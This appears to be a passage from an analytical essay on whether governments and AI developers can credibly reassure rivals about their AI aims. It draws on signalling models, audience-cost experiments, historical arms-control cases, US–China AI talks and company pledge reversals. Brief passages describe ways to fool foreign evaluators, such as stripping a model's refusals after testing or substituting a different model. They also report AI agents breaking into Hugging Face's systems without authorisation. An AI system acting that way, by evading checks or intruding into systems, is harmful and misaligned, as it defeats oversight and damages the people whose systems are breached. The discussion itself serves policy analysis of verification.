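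Two further problems make the required penalty hard to achieve. The first is power shift. The penalty has to bind a sender that has become far stronger since it made the promise, which in the model means that *g* grows while *m* shrinks. A fine that looks ruinous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied, and the foreign governments that were supposed to punish it may no longer be able to.

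The second is the type shift problem. If the receiver thinks a benign government will turn aggressive with probability *p* before the advantage arrives, its expected loss from waiting is *p* × *h*, and it holds back only if *p* is no more than *c*/*h*. This formula is hard to reconcile with the tying-hands solution, since a penalty of at least *g* would also restrain a government that turned aggressive. Type shift undermines reassurance when the receiver is relying on the sender's character, or when new leaders value dominance so much that the old penalty no longer deters them.

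### What changes if the prize is an ordinary lead

Much of this pessimism follows from the model's assumptions that the sender is certain to obtain a decisive advantage and can exploit it with almost no risk. Patell and Guest identify the low risk as the main difference from Fearon's model, in which carrying out a threat means fighting a war that the sender might lose. They also assume that every signal is equally burdensome for a benign sender and a pretender, which amounts to assuming that signals can't tell the two apart.

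Suppose instead that the prize is an ordinary lead, worth 5 to a strategic sender rather than 50. A penalty of 5 would then be enough to make it keep its promise, and foreign governments would still be strong enough to impose one. The sender could also separate the types if it found a measure that caused them different losses. A strategic sender would accept a loss of up to 15 to avoid an attack, so a measure would separate the types if the benign type lost 6 and the strategic type lost 16, but not if the strategic type lost only 14. With the larger prize, the strategic type would have to lose more than 60 and the benign type less than 10.

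The receiver also has less to fear from exploitation. If it would lose 20 instead of 100, it should hold back at any risk up to 50 per cent, and if it would lose less than it would by attacking, it should never attack.

Even a decisive advantage may be worth less than is assumed in the model. Delaney distinguishes it from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which would let its holder succeed at negligible cost. An American government with only a decisive advantage could defeat China but might still prefer not to try. A confrontation would divert resources from rapid economic growth, forfeit gains from trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Each of these costs lowers *g*, and so lowers the penalty a promise needs. If China could keep close behind by stealing or copying American models, a decisive advantage might never arise.

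### Signals that help without separating

Patell and Guest's model starts with a receiver that attacks unless a signal persuades it otherwise. A real receiver starts with some degree of suspicion, and the sender only has to bring that below the level at which the receiver would attack. If the receiver would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being exploited, that level is a 10 per cent chance that the sender is a pretender.

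Suppose a receiver puts the chance that a sender is strategic at 15 per cent, and 90 per cent of benign senders and 50 per cent of strategic ones would send a certain signal. Out of 1,000 such senders, 150 are strategic and 850 benign. Of these, 75 strategic senders and 765 benign ones send the signal, so a receiver that sees it should put the risk at 75 in 840, or about 9 per cent. The receiver holds back, even though half of the strategic senders send the signal.

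Of the 160 senders that stay silent, 75 are strategic, so suspicion of a silent sender rises to 47 per cent. Once a receiver expects a signal, an honest sender that omits it, perhaps because of cost or secrecy, is in more danger than if nobody had ever sent one.

A more suspicious receiver needs more signals. If suspicion starts at 40 per cent, one signal of this kind lowers it to 27 per cent, a second to 17, a third to just over 10, and a fourth to 6, so the sender needs four. The signals must also be independent, meaning that the receiver cannot infer from a strategic sender's decision to fake one whether it would fake the others. This condition is hard to meet, because a government that has decided to deceive its rival will probably send every signal it can. If the same half of pretenders would send all four signals, and benign senders are also all-or-nothing, the four together lower suspicion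 only to 27 per cent, the same as one signal alone. A signal that both types send at equal rates does not change suspicion at all, however often the sender repeats it and however much it gives up to send it.

The threshold also depends on what the receiver can do. Suppose that hacking the data centre would protect the receiver as well as a missile strike, but the receiver would lose only 2 by doing it. The receiver should then act whenever its suspicion is above 2 per cent. If its suspicion starts at 15 per cent, the sender would need four independent signals instead of one to prevent the hack, so reassurance that is enough to prevent a war may not prevent sabotage.

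### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

Quek's participants judged threats, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over to reassurance. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that reassurance is harder to make believable than the claims a state makes in coercive bargaining. A state that wants a concession has a motive to exaggerate how far its goals conflict with its rival's and how hard it would fight for them, while a state trying to reassure its rival has a motive to understate the conflict.

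As a state grows stronger, its threats become more credible and its reassurances less so. If it is willing to fight today, it will be more willing when it is stronger, but if it cooperates today, it may be doing so only because it is weak. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved just as well, to avoid provoking opposition while its economy grew. A state that expects AI to make it much stronger is in the same position.

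A similar argument appears in a recent exchange about how to read China's official statements. According to one of the letters that Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) sent to *International Security*, Beijing's tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same. If that is right, a receiver could judge a sender's goals correctly and still mispredict its conduct.

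Honest reassurance also tends to require a greater sacrifice than an honest threat. A state that buys weapons to show its resolve can use them if it has to fight, and a leader who means a public threat loses nothing by making it. Reassurance usually involves giving something up. A state that cuts its forces to calm one rival exposes itself to others, and a company that delays a model to calm a foreign government loses customers to competitors that did not delay. These side effects can raise the benign sender's total loss from 6 to 12 when trust is worth only 10. The benign sender then falls back on weaker gestures, which a pretender can copy without losing more than it gains.

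The receiver may also be unsure of the motive behind an act. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, military power, control of trade or national identity, and the United States would worry much more about some of these motives than others. A sender with hostile aims will pick the least alarming explanation. In the 1930s Nazi Germany presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. AI developers can easily offer innocent explanations too. A company that refuses to show outsiders its model weights may be protecting a trade secret or a weapons project, and it would claim to be protecting a trade secret in either case.

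In bargaining, even cheap talk can reveal something about a state's priorities. A state that says it cares most about one issue weakens its claim to concessions on the others, so it has little reason to lie about which issue that is.

Yoder leaves open that reassurance can work. He cites formal models in which signals remain partly credible despite a shift in power, helped by steps that the receiver takes. The receiver can oppose every rising state a little, regardless of its behavior, so that a hostile one gains less by pretending, or it can withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves without constraints. A sender acting alone cannot count on the receiver to do either. Yoder's comparison is also conceptual. He bases his claim that honest reassurance requires more sacrifice on mechanisms that other scholars have described, and grants that how often states can tie their hands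 with little sacrifice is an empirical question.

### Can one government know another's intentions?

Some scholars think the effort is close to futile. John Mearsheimer builds his theory of great-power politics on the assumption that states can never be certain of one another's intentions. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, concludes that neither a rival's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so he expects competition to remain the norm.

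In *Correspondence* (2016), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato's article. Glaser and Kydd had both developed theories in which states learn about each other from costly behaviour. In Kydd's account, as Yoder describes it, two states might begin with a trade treaty and use the trust it builds to attempt a security treaty. This example is flawed, because a state may be friendly about trade but hostile about territory. Glaser and Kydd also argue that a state can show limited aims by buying defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. Both acknowledge that this is expensive for a state that wants only security. It also works only if the rival can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, and a rival cannot separate offensive from defensive uses of general AI models.

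Mearsheimer is surely right that certainty is out of reach, but a receiver with a 10 per cent threshold for suspicion does not need it. Rosato's claim is more damaging, because if behaviour were no guide at all, benign and strategic types would send every signal at the same rate, and no signal would change the receiver's suspicion. That is a strong claim to make about every possible signal. The sceptics have a stronger case when the feared harm is extreme. If exploitation would cost the receiver 1,000 instead of 100, its threshold falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and evidence that would reassure it in an ordinary dispute is no longer enough.

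The strongest sceptics of reassurance about AI reason from stakes of that kind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." They argue that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, and they prefer to rely on the threat of sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

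Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its AI projects against sabotage and refuses demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. If belligerent states are more likely than peaceful ones to harden their projects, then peaceful states are more likely to leave theirs exposed, and a rival should take some reassurance from an exposed project. How much depends on how many belligerent states would also leave their projects exposed, for instance because protection would slow them down. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that defending a project would make a developer much less competitive, so the inference may be weak.

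*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would risk great-power war, loss of control of the system and damage to liberal democracy, so a state that understood these risks would prefer mutual restraint to racing. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would race whatever it expected. If every government preferred to race while its rival held back, there would be no benign type for a signal to reveal. If Katzke and Futerman are right, benign types exist, but a government that accepts their argument still has to find out whether its rival accepts it too.

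## What can a public declaration achieve?

A declaration is the quickest measure available to a state or company acting alone. A president can announce that the country will never use AI against another state's sovereignty, and a company can publish a list of uses it will refuse. Making such a statement requires almost no sacrifice. It can still be credible if breaking it later would seriously harm the speaker, who then has a strong reason to keep it.

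### How a broken promise acquires a price

"Audience cost" is political scientists' term for what leaders lose with voters, allies or other governments when they go back on a public commitment. It can restrain a leader only if people notice the breach, object to it and have some way to punish the leader for it. To be reassured, the rival must also expect all this in advance.

The easiest part of making a declaration credible may be convincing the rival that the leader would suffer politically at home for breaking it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* describes a survey experiment on 1,404 Americans, which tested whether people in a threatened country recognize that a foreign leader would suffer this way for backing down. They did, and they expected a dictator to suffer about as much as an elected leader. The experiment dealt with threats, so it is only suggestive about promises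 of peace. If the result carries over, a public promise could bind President Xi in American eyes about as well as it could bind President Trump in Chinese eyes.

A breach is harder to notice when the promise concerns AI, and a penalty restrains a sender only in proportion to the chance of exposure. If a strategic sender would gain 5 by breaking its word, as in the earlier example of an ordinary lead, a penalty of 5 is enough when exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is one in four, the penalty has to be 20. At the same chance of exposure, a decisive advantage worth 50 requires a penalty of 200. Because a false purpose is hard to detect, a promise about the purpose of a training run is weak even before considering how angry the audience would be.

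### Why a promise to a rival is cheap to break

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Other governments might mind more and could respond by refusing the next deal or request for help, but the power shift described earlier would weaken that threat. Patell and Guest think the country would still have some reason to keep its promise, because a country that could outgrow its rivals might prefer being admired to ruling as a hated hegemon. They do not expect this preference alone to make a promise credible.

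Libya shows how little penalty a broken assurance may bring. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) recounts that Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, arguably breaking those assurances. Barack Obama had by then succeeded George W. Bush as president, and he won re-election the next year.

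There is some evidence that voters care whether a leader keeps a public promise. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans disapproved of a hypothetical president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the experiment but could not reproduce the result. In both studies the promise was to stay out of a war, and breaking such a promise puts the country's own soldiers at risk. Voters might see using an AI advantage against a rival as much safer, and so have less reason to object.

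### What the experiments on assurances found

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro studied what makes an assurance believable when a powerful state is also making demands. In March 2018 they gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise China's claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to put pressure on American forces if the United States refuses, and promises peaceful relations if it agrees.

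The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, while others read that the United States was. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, while others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. All respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces even if it got the islands.

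Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam believed China's assurance more, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Chinese military superiority lowered belief by 0.18 points. The good record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand, and it did not weaken China's threat. This last result is encouraging for a state that wants to calm a rival without looking weak.

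Both effects are small. China's record accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and China's power for less than 1 per cent. The good record moved the average answer from slightly below the midpoint of the scale, which meant "as likely as not", to just above it. Cebul and colleagues argue that using a sample of ordinary citizens makes this a hard test, because officials are more used to thinking several moves ahead. They may be right, but an intelligence service would also have far more evidence than one episode with Vietnam.

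Another problem with the experiment is that the China that broke its agreement had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression and cared little about the broken agreement. Takei (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite on audience costs, separated the two. In May 2024 he surveyed 1,515 American adults, who read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Every version described the same build-up, but half of the respondents also learned that it departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint.

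Respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments. News of the broken promise lowered China's score by 0.40 points and the share of people inclined to believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by much less, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share inclined to believe it fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). The gap between the two countries was significant on both measures.

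The Americans in this survey judged a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's. If people elsewhere do the same, a state that breaks a promise to its rival will lose the most credibility with governments that already distrust it, while its allies will tend to forgive it. Those allies are usually the countries whose trade and military help it most needs. If the United States broke a promise to China, the countries that could hurt it most by withdrawing support would then be the least likely to punish it.

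The results were less clear when Takei measured the damage in other ways, by asking about support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did not lose more than Japan on any of these measures. Respondents who no longer believed a country's promises were still willing to deal with it. The study also leaves open whether the prospect of such a loss makes a promise more believable.

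### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures. He asked for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, and over the next few years the army destroyed its stocks.

For the Soviet Union, this was a promise about purpose in a field where peaceful and military work look alike. National Security Decision Memorandum 35, which put the policy into effect, allowed research into the offensive uses of biological agents where the United States needed it to work out its defences. A foreign observer who found an American laboratory growing a lethal strain therefore could not have told from the strain whether Nixon had kept his word.

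Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the American announcement. They knew that the Americans had ordered their stocks destroyed and that many weapons scientists had lost their jobs, but they concluded that the American programme had gone deeper underground. Alibek joined the Soviet programme only in 1975, so although he is a good witness to what its staff believed, his account is weak evidence of what the Politburo thought in 1969.

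The Soviet programme grew after Nixon ended the American one. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within two years set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation under the agency that ran the country's microbiological industry. Biopreparat made real vaccines and medicines, but it also developed weapons. Its institutes and factories, together with the military's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had strong suspicions after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. They learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

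Soviet leaders had reasons to build Biopreparat besides disbelief in Nixon. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas give much of the credit to ambitious scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would transform biological weapons and that the country had fallen behind. Soviet leaders might have made the same choice even if they had fully believed Nixon, since a secret arsenal is more valuable when a rival has disarmed.

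Washington may also have undermined its own message. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. If he was right, the FBI was trying to frighten Moscow while the president was trying to reassure it, and Soviet intelligence had what looked like first-hand evidence that the public declaration was a lie.

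The renunciation did help advance the negotiations for the Convention, and it made it awkward for other governments to defend such weapons openly. It also saved money on a weapon that American officials thought they could do without, because they had nuclear ones. Having little need for germ weapons made the decision easy to keep but weakened it as a signal, since a hostile government that saw little use in them would have given them up just as readily.

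### A promise that debris would expose

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, the sea or the air. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites in such a test and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit.

Harris made no claim about what American satellites or missiles were for. Other countries would see the debris from a test, so exposure was almost certain and even a moderate penalty had its full effect.

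Canada made the same commitment in May 2022. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France followed before the end of the year, and by the end of 2023, 37 countries had made it. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution that called on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Apart from the United States, these three were the only countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile.

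The states that followed the United States therefore gave up tests that they had never carried out, and the states whose restraint would have mattered most did not join. Russia and China objected that the pledge left countries free to build and deploy anti-satellite weapons. They had a point, because the American navy had destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and the United States kept its interceptors. The pledge gave Russia no reason to think better of American intentions in space, although Russia could be fairly sure that the United States would keep it.

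An AI developer faces the same choice between the two kinds of promise. Declaring that its training runs have no military purpose would resemble Nixon's announcement. Promising not to attack a rival's power grid, as suggested earlier, would be closer to Harris's, although attributing a cyberattack is harder than tracking debris.

### What Washington and Beijing have declared about AI

China has come closer than the United States to declaring that it seeks no strategic advantage from AI. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, similarly called the talks with Washington a path to "AI for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

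These statements cost China little. A country that is behind in a technology gains from rules that restrain the leader, whatever it intends to do once it catches up. China's national AI plan of 2017 also set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and called for closer ties between civilian and military research. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

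The American government made general promises to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Patell and Guest suggest it could build on these. It has not said that its AI programme has no strategic aim, and its statements to Beijing have been about shared dangers.

Those talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The Chinese side counts a September session, held as part of trade consultations in the United States, as the first (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The American side described the session planned for November as the first.

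The two presidents confirmed the dialogue at their Washington summit later in September but did not fully agree on what to call its subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

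Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September session, and officials scheduled the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men manage economic policy, and neither commands the forces that the other side worries about.

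The planned channel for incident warnings could still provide some useful reassurance by helping a government judge an attack after it has begun. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without authorisation. A government warned early of such a break-in has some reason to treat it as an accident, and it can compare the warning with the attacked machines' logs. Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

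Regular talks may also help with the problem that intentions change. Patell and Guest argue that officials who keep meeting can renew their assurances and find out whether the other side believes them. Otherwise, a sender may not learn that its promises have failed until the rival acts. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought that the dialogue could build some confidence, but that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

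The most specific declaration is the Shenzhen understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as describing this understanding and, in the same sentence, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

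Breaches of an unwritten promise with two meanings are hard to prove, so the promise creates almost no audience cost. It also does not limit the strategic use of AI, because a general can approve every decision personally and still win a war with AI's help. Xi had reached a similar understanding with President Biden in 2024 about the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but that rule was narrower and clearer, and neither side had much to gain from breaking it.

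Such assurances can expire when the leaders who give them leave office. Trump, with about two years left in office, told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Talk of winning

China hears what American officials tell voters as well as the reassurances they offer Beijing. The White House named its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and in it Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On the day Bessent described the understanding on military AI, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the two remarks. A Chinese analyst could reasonably give more weight to the remark about the lead,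 because a government trying to lull its rival would have no reason to make it.

Race rhetoric is still weak evidence of a strategic aim, since benign governments also use it to win budgets and votes. Suppose that 60 per cent of benign governments and 90 per cent of strategic ones would talk this way, and that the receiver initially sees a 15 per cent chance that the government is strategic. Hearing the rhetoric raises that estimate to about 21 per cent. If the government avoids the rhetoric, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent. With the 10 per cent threshold used earlier, the receiver would attack in the first case but not in the second.

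These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a government might achieve more by no longer talking about dominance than by making a new pledge, though this would be harder. It would have to give up something it values at home and persuade its other officials to stop too. A government with a strategic aim could still decide that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

Actions can outweigh both kinds of talk. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting while its commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Export controls show that Washington wants China to stay behind, which is half of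 what China fears, but they do not prove an intention to attack anyone.

### Company pledges and their reversals

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The company said in the same document that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas.

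Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. Five months later Google signed its Pentagon contract. Employees and human rights groups criticised the change, but any damage to the company was too small to prevent it, and the new policy opened up business that the old one had put in doubt. OpenAI had already removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024.

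In its best-known reversal, Anthropic dropped a promise from its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The change came in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. Under that version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

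The reason the pledge failed is relevant here, even though the pledge did not concern strategic aims. A company that keeps a promise while its competitors make none sacrifices more as the competition gets closer, and at some point even a sincere company breaks its promise. A foreign government that saw this happen would have to discount any unilateral pledge that becomes harder to keep over time, even if it thought well of the people who made it.

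Published pledges can still be useful because a change to them can serve as a warning. Google and Anthropic both changed their policies in public, so anyone could compare the old and new texts and see what had been removed. Google's deletion came before its new contract, which is the kind of early warning Brundage asks for. This works only while companies change their policies before their behaviour, and a company that wanted to hide military work would leave its published policy unchanged.

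### Can a company's promise bind its government?

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested what happens when a company holds to its terms. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop its two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private production for national defence.

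Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. He refused to give way. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth went ahead with the designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

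Anthropic kept its promise, and the government did not use the Defense Production Act to force the company to break it. American law gave Anthropic a way to resist, at least for a while. But the Pentagon could get a similar model from a competitor, so Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic and left the United States with nearly the same military options. A pledge by every leading developer would be harder to get around, but it would also give the government a much stronger reason to compel them to break it.

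Even if Anthropic's terms had been fully binding, they would have offered China very little. One exception protected Americans from surveillance, and the other kept a human in charge of weapons that might still be aimed at Chinese forces. In his statement refusing the Pentagon's demands, Amodei supported using AI for foreign intelligence and to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He was trying to reassure Americans about their own government and had no reason to reassure Beijing.

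A Chinese company would find it even harder to make a promise that outsiders could rely on. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer could publish the same two exceptions as Anthropic. But if the army then asked it to drop them, an American analyst would probably never hear about the request, let alone read the company's refusal.

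## What would foreign observers learn inside an AI project?

An American expert working in the Chinese developer's offices would have a better chance of hearing about the army's request. A Chinese engineer inside an American company would be in a similar position. Governments have let rivals' experts into sensitive sites before. In autumn 2026, two American AI companies agreed to let outsiders work on their premises, although none represented a rival state.

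### Five levels of access

Suppose the company with the office assistant has no strategic aim and decides to admit engineers from the rival government. What the engineers learn, and what the company gives away, depends on how much access they get.

| Access | Purpose | Completeness | Non-use | What the company gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of the data centre | Almost nothing | The size of this site | Nothing | Layout, power supply and cooling, all useful for sabotage |
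| Interviews with staff | What employees believe the work is for | Hints of other projects, if somebody talks | Present plans | Trade secrets, and the names of people worth recruiting |
| Tests of a finished model | What the model can do | Nothing about other models | Whether this version refuses hostile tasks | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Training records | Military data or customers, if the records include them | Other runs on the same machines | Nothing after the last entry | Training methods and military customers |
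| Permanent presence | How the company makes its decisions | New projects at this site | Early warning of a change of plan | Potentially all of the above, including a chance to steal the model weights |

A data-centre tour is the easiest kind of access to grant and the least informative. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, contrast it with an inspection of a uranium plant. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much higher enrichment than a power station. Computations leave no physical traces for a visitor to measure. Visitors could count racks and check the building against their satellite pictures. They would also see where the power comes in and which equipment would be hard to replace.

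Foreign observers may learn things from a project's employees that they would not learn from its machines. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four of Biopreparat's institutes in the Soviet Union. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that a British inspector, David Kelly, asked a technician at a Siberian virus institute about his work. The technician mentioned smallpox, which the institute was not supposed to have.

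*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways to check how a state uses large amounts of compute. Both are simple and could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many people share the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An AI developer could keep that group very small. The Siberian technician knew which virus he was handling, whereas an engineer on a pre-training run may sincerely believe that the model is for offices, because only a few executives know who else will get it.

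Testing a finished model gives away little if the visitors question it over a network connection and never hold its weights. They learn what it can do and which requests it refuses. But test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The company could also remove the refusals from a copy after the visitors leave, or show them a different model from the one it worries about. Brundage would pay whistleblowers to expose such a substitution.

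Training records include datasets, code, test results and logs. An observer with access to all of them would see any military fine-tuning set that the company kept among them. Trusted computers could check that the records are genuine by repeating parts of the training and comparing the results, but Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to fool this check. Even genuine records of pre-training would be consistent with either a civilian or a military purpose, and sharing them would reveal the company's methods to a competitor.

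Foreign observers would also have far too much to read. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from Redwood and METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Foreign observers would have to settle whose AI does the reading. The company would probably not let a rival's agents read its training code, and the rival would have little reason to trust the company's agents.

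Permanent observers can follow decisions as the company makes them. Anthropic, which has begun to host some, compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can predict AI progress well enough to make a similar calculation. A permanent observer doesn't need a schedule and might notice a change of plan early. But she sees only one company, and after a year she knows more of its secrets than a short-term visitor could learn.

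### Argentina and Brazil open their enrichment plants

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil both refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had nuclear plants closed to international inspectors. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. In July 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín took Brazil's president, José Sarney, and Brazilian nuclear experts to see the plant.

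Sarney told Alfonsín that September, before the public knew, that Brazil had mastered enrichment too. Alfonsín attended the opening of the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988. Later that year Sarney visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was building a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel.

The visiting Argentine and Brazilian experts could see what kind of nuclear technology the other country had and roughly how far it had got. They had no right to take samples or audit stocks of nuclear material, so they could not rule out a weapons programme. Even so, each government concluded that it could deal openly with the other. Julio Carasales, an Argentine diplomat, argued in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (1995) that the visits did much to reduce suspicion.

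The presidents' tours did not show that Argentina and Brazil had disclosed all their nuclear sites. In 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had reported that the Brazilian air force had dug a deep shaft at its Serra do Cachimbo base, apparently for a nuclear test, but the tours did not go there. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed the shaft in front of cameras in September 1990. Two months later the countries agreed to keep joint accounts of their nuclear material, and in 1991 they created an agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

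The visits were only one cause of this success. The two countries had settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and both resented American pressure to accept international inspections. The visits let leaders who already wanted a better relationship show this to each other and to their own armed forces.

### American legislators at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union opened a military site in the same year with much less success. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland might help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space,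 which the treaty allowed.

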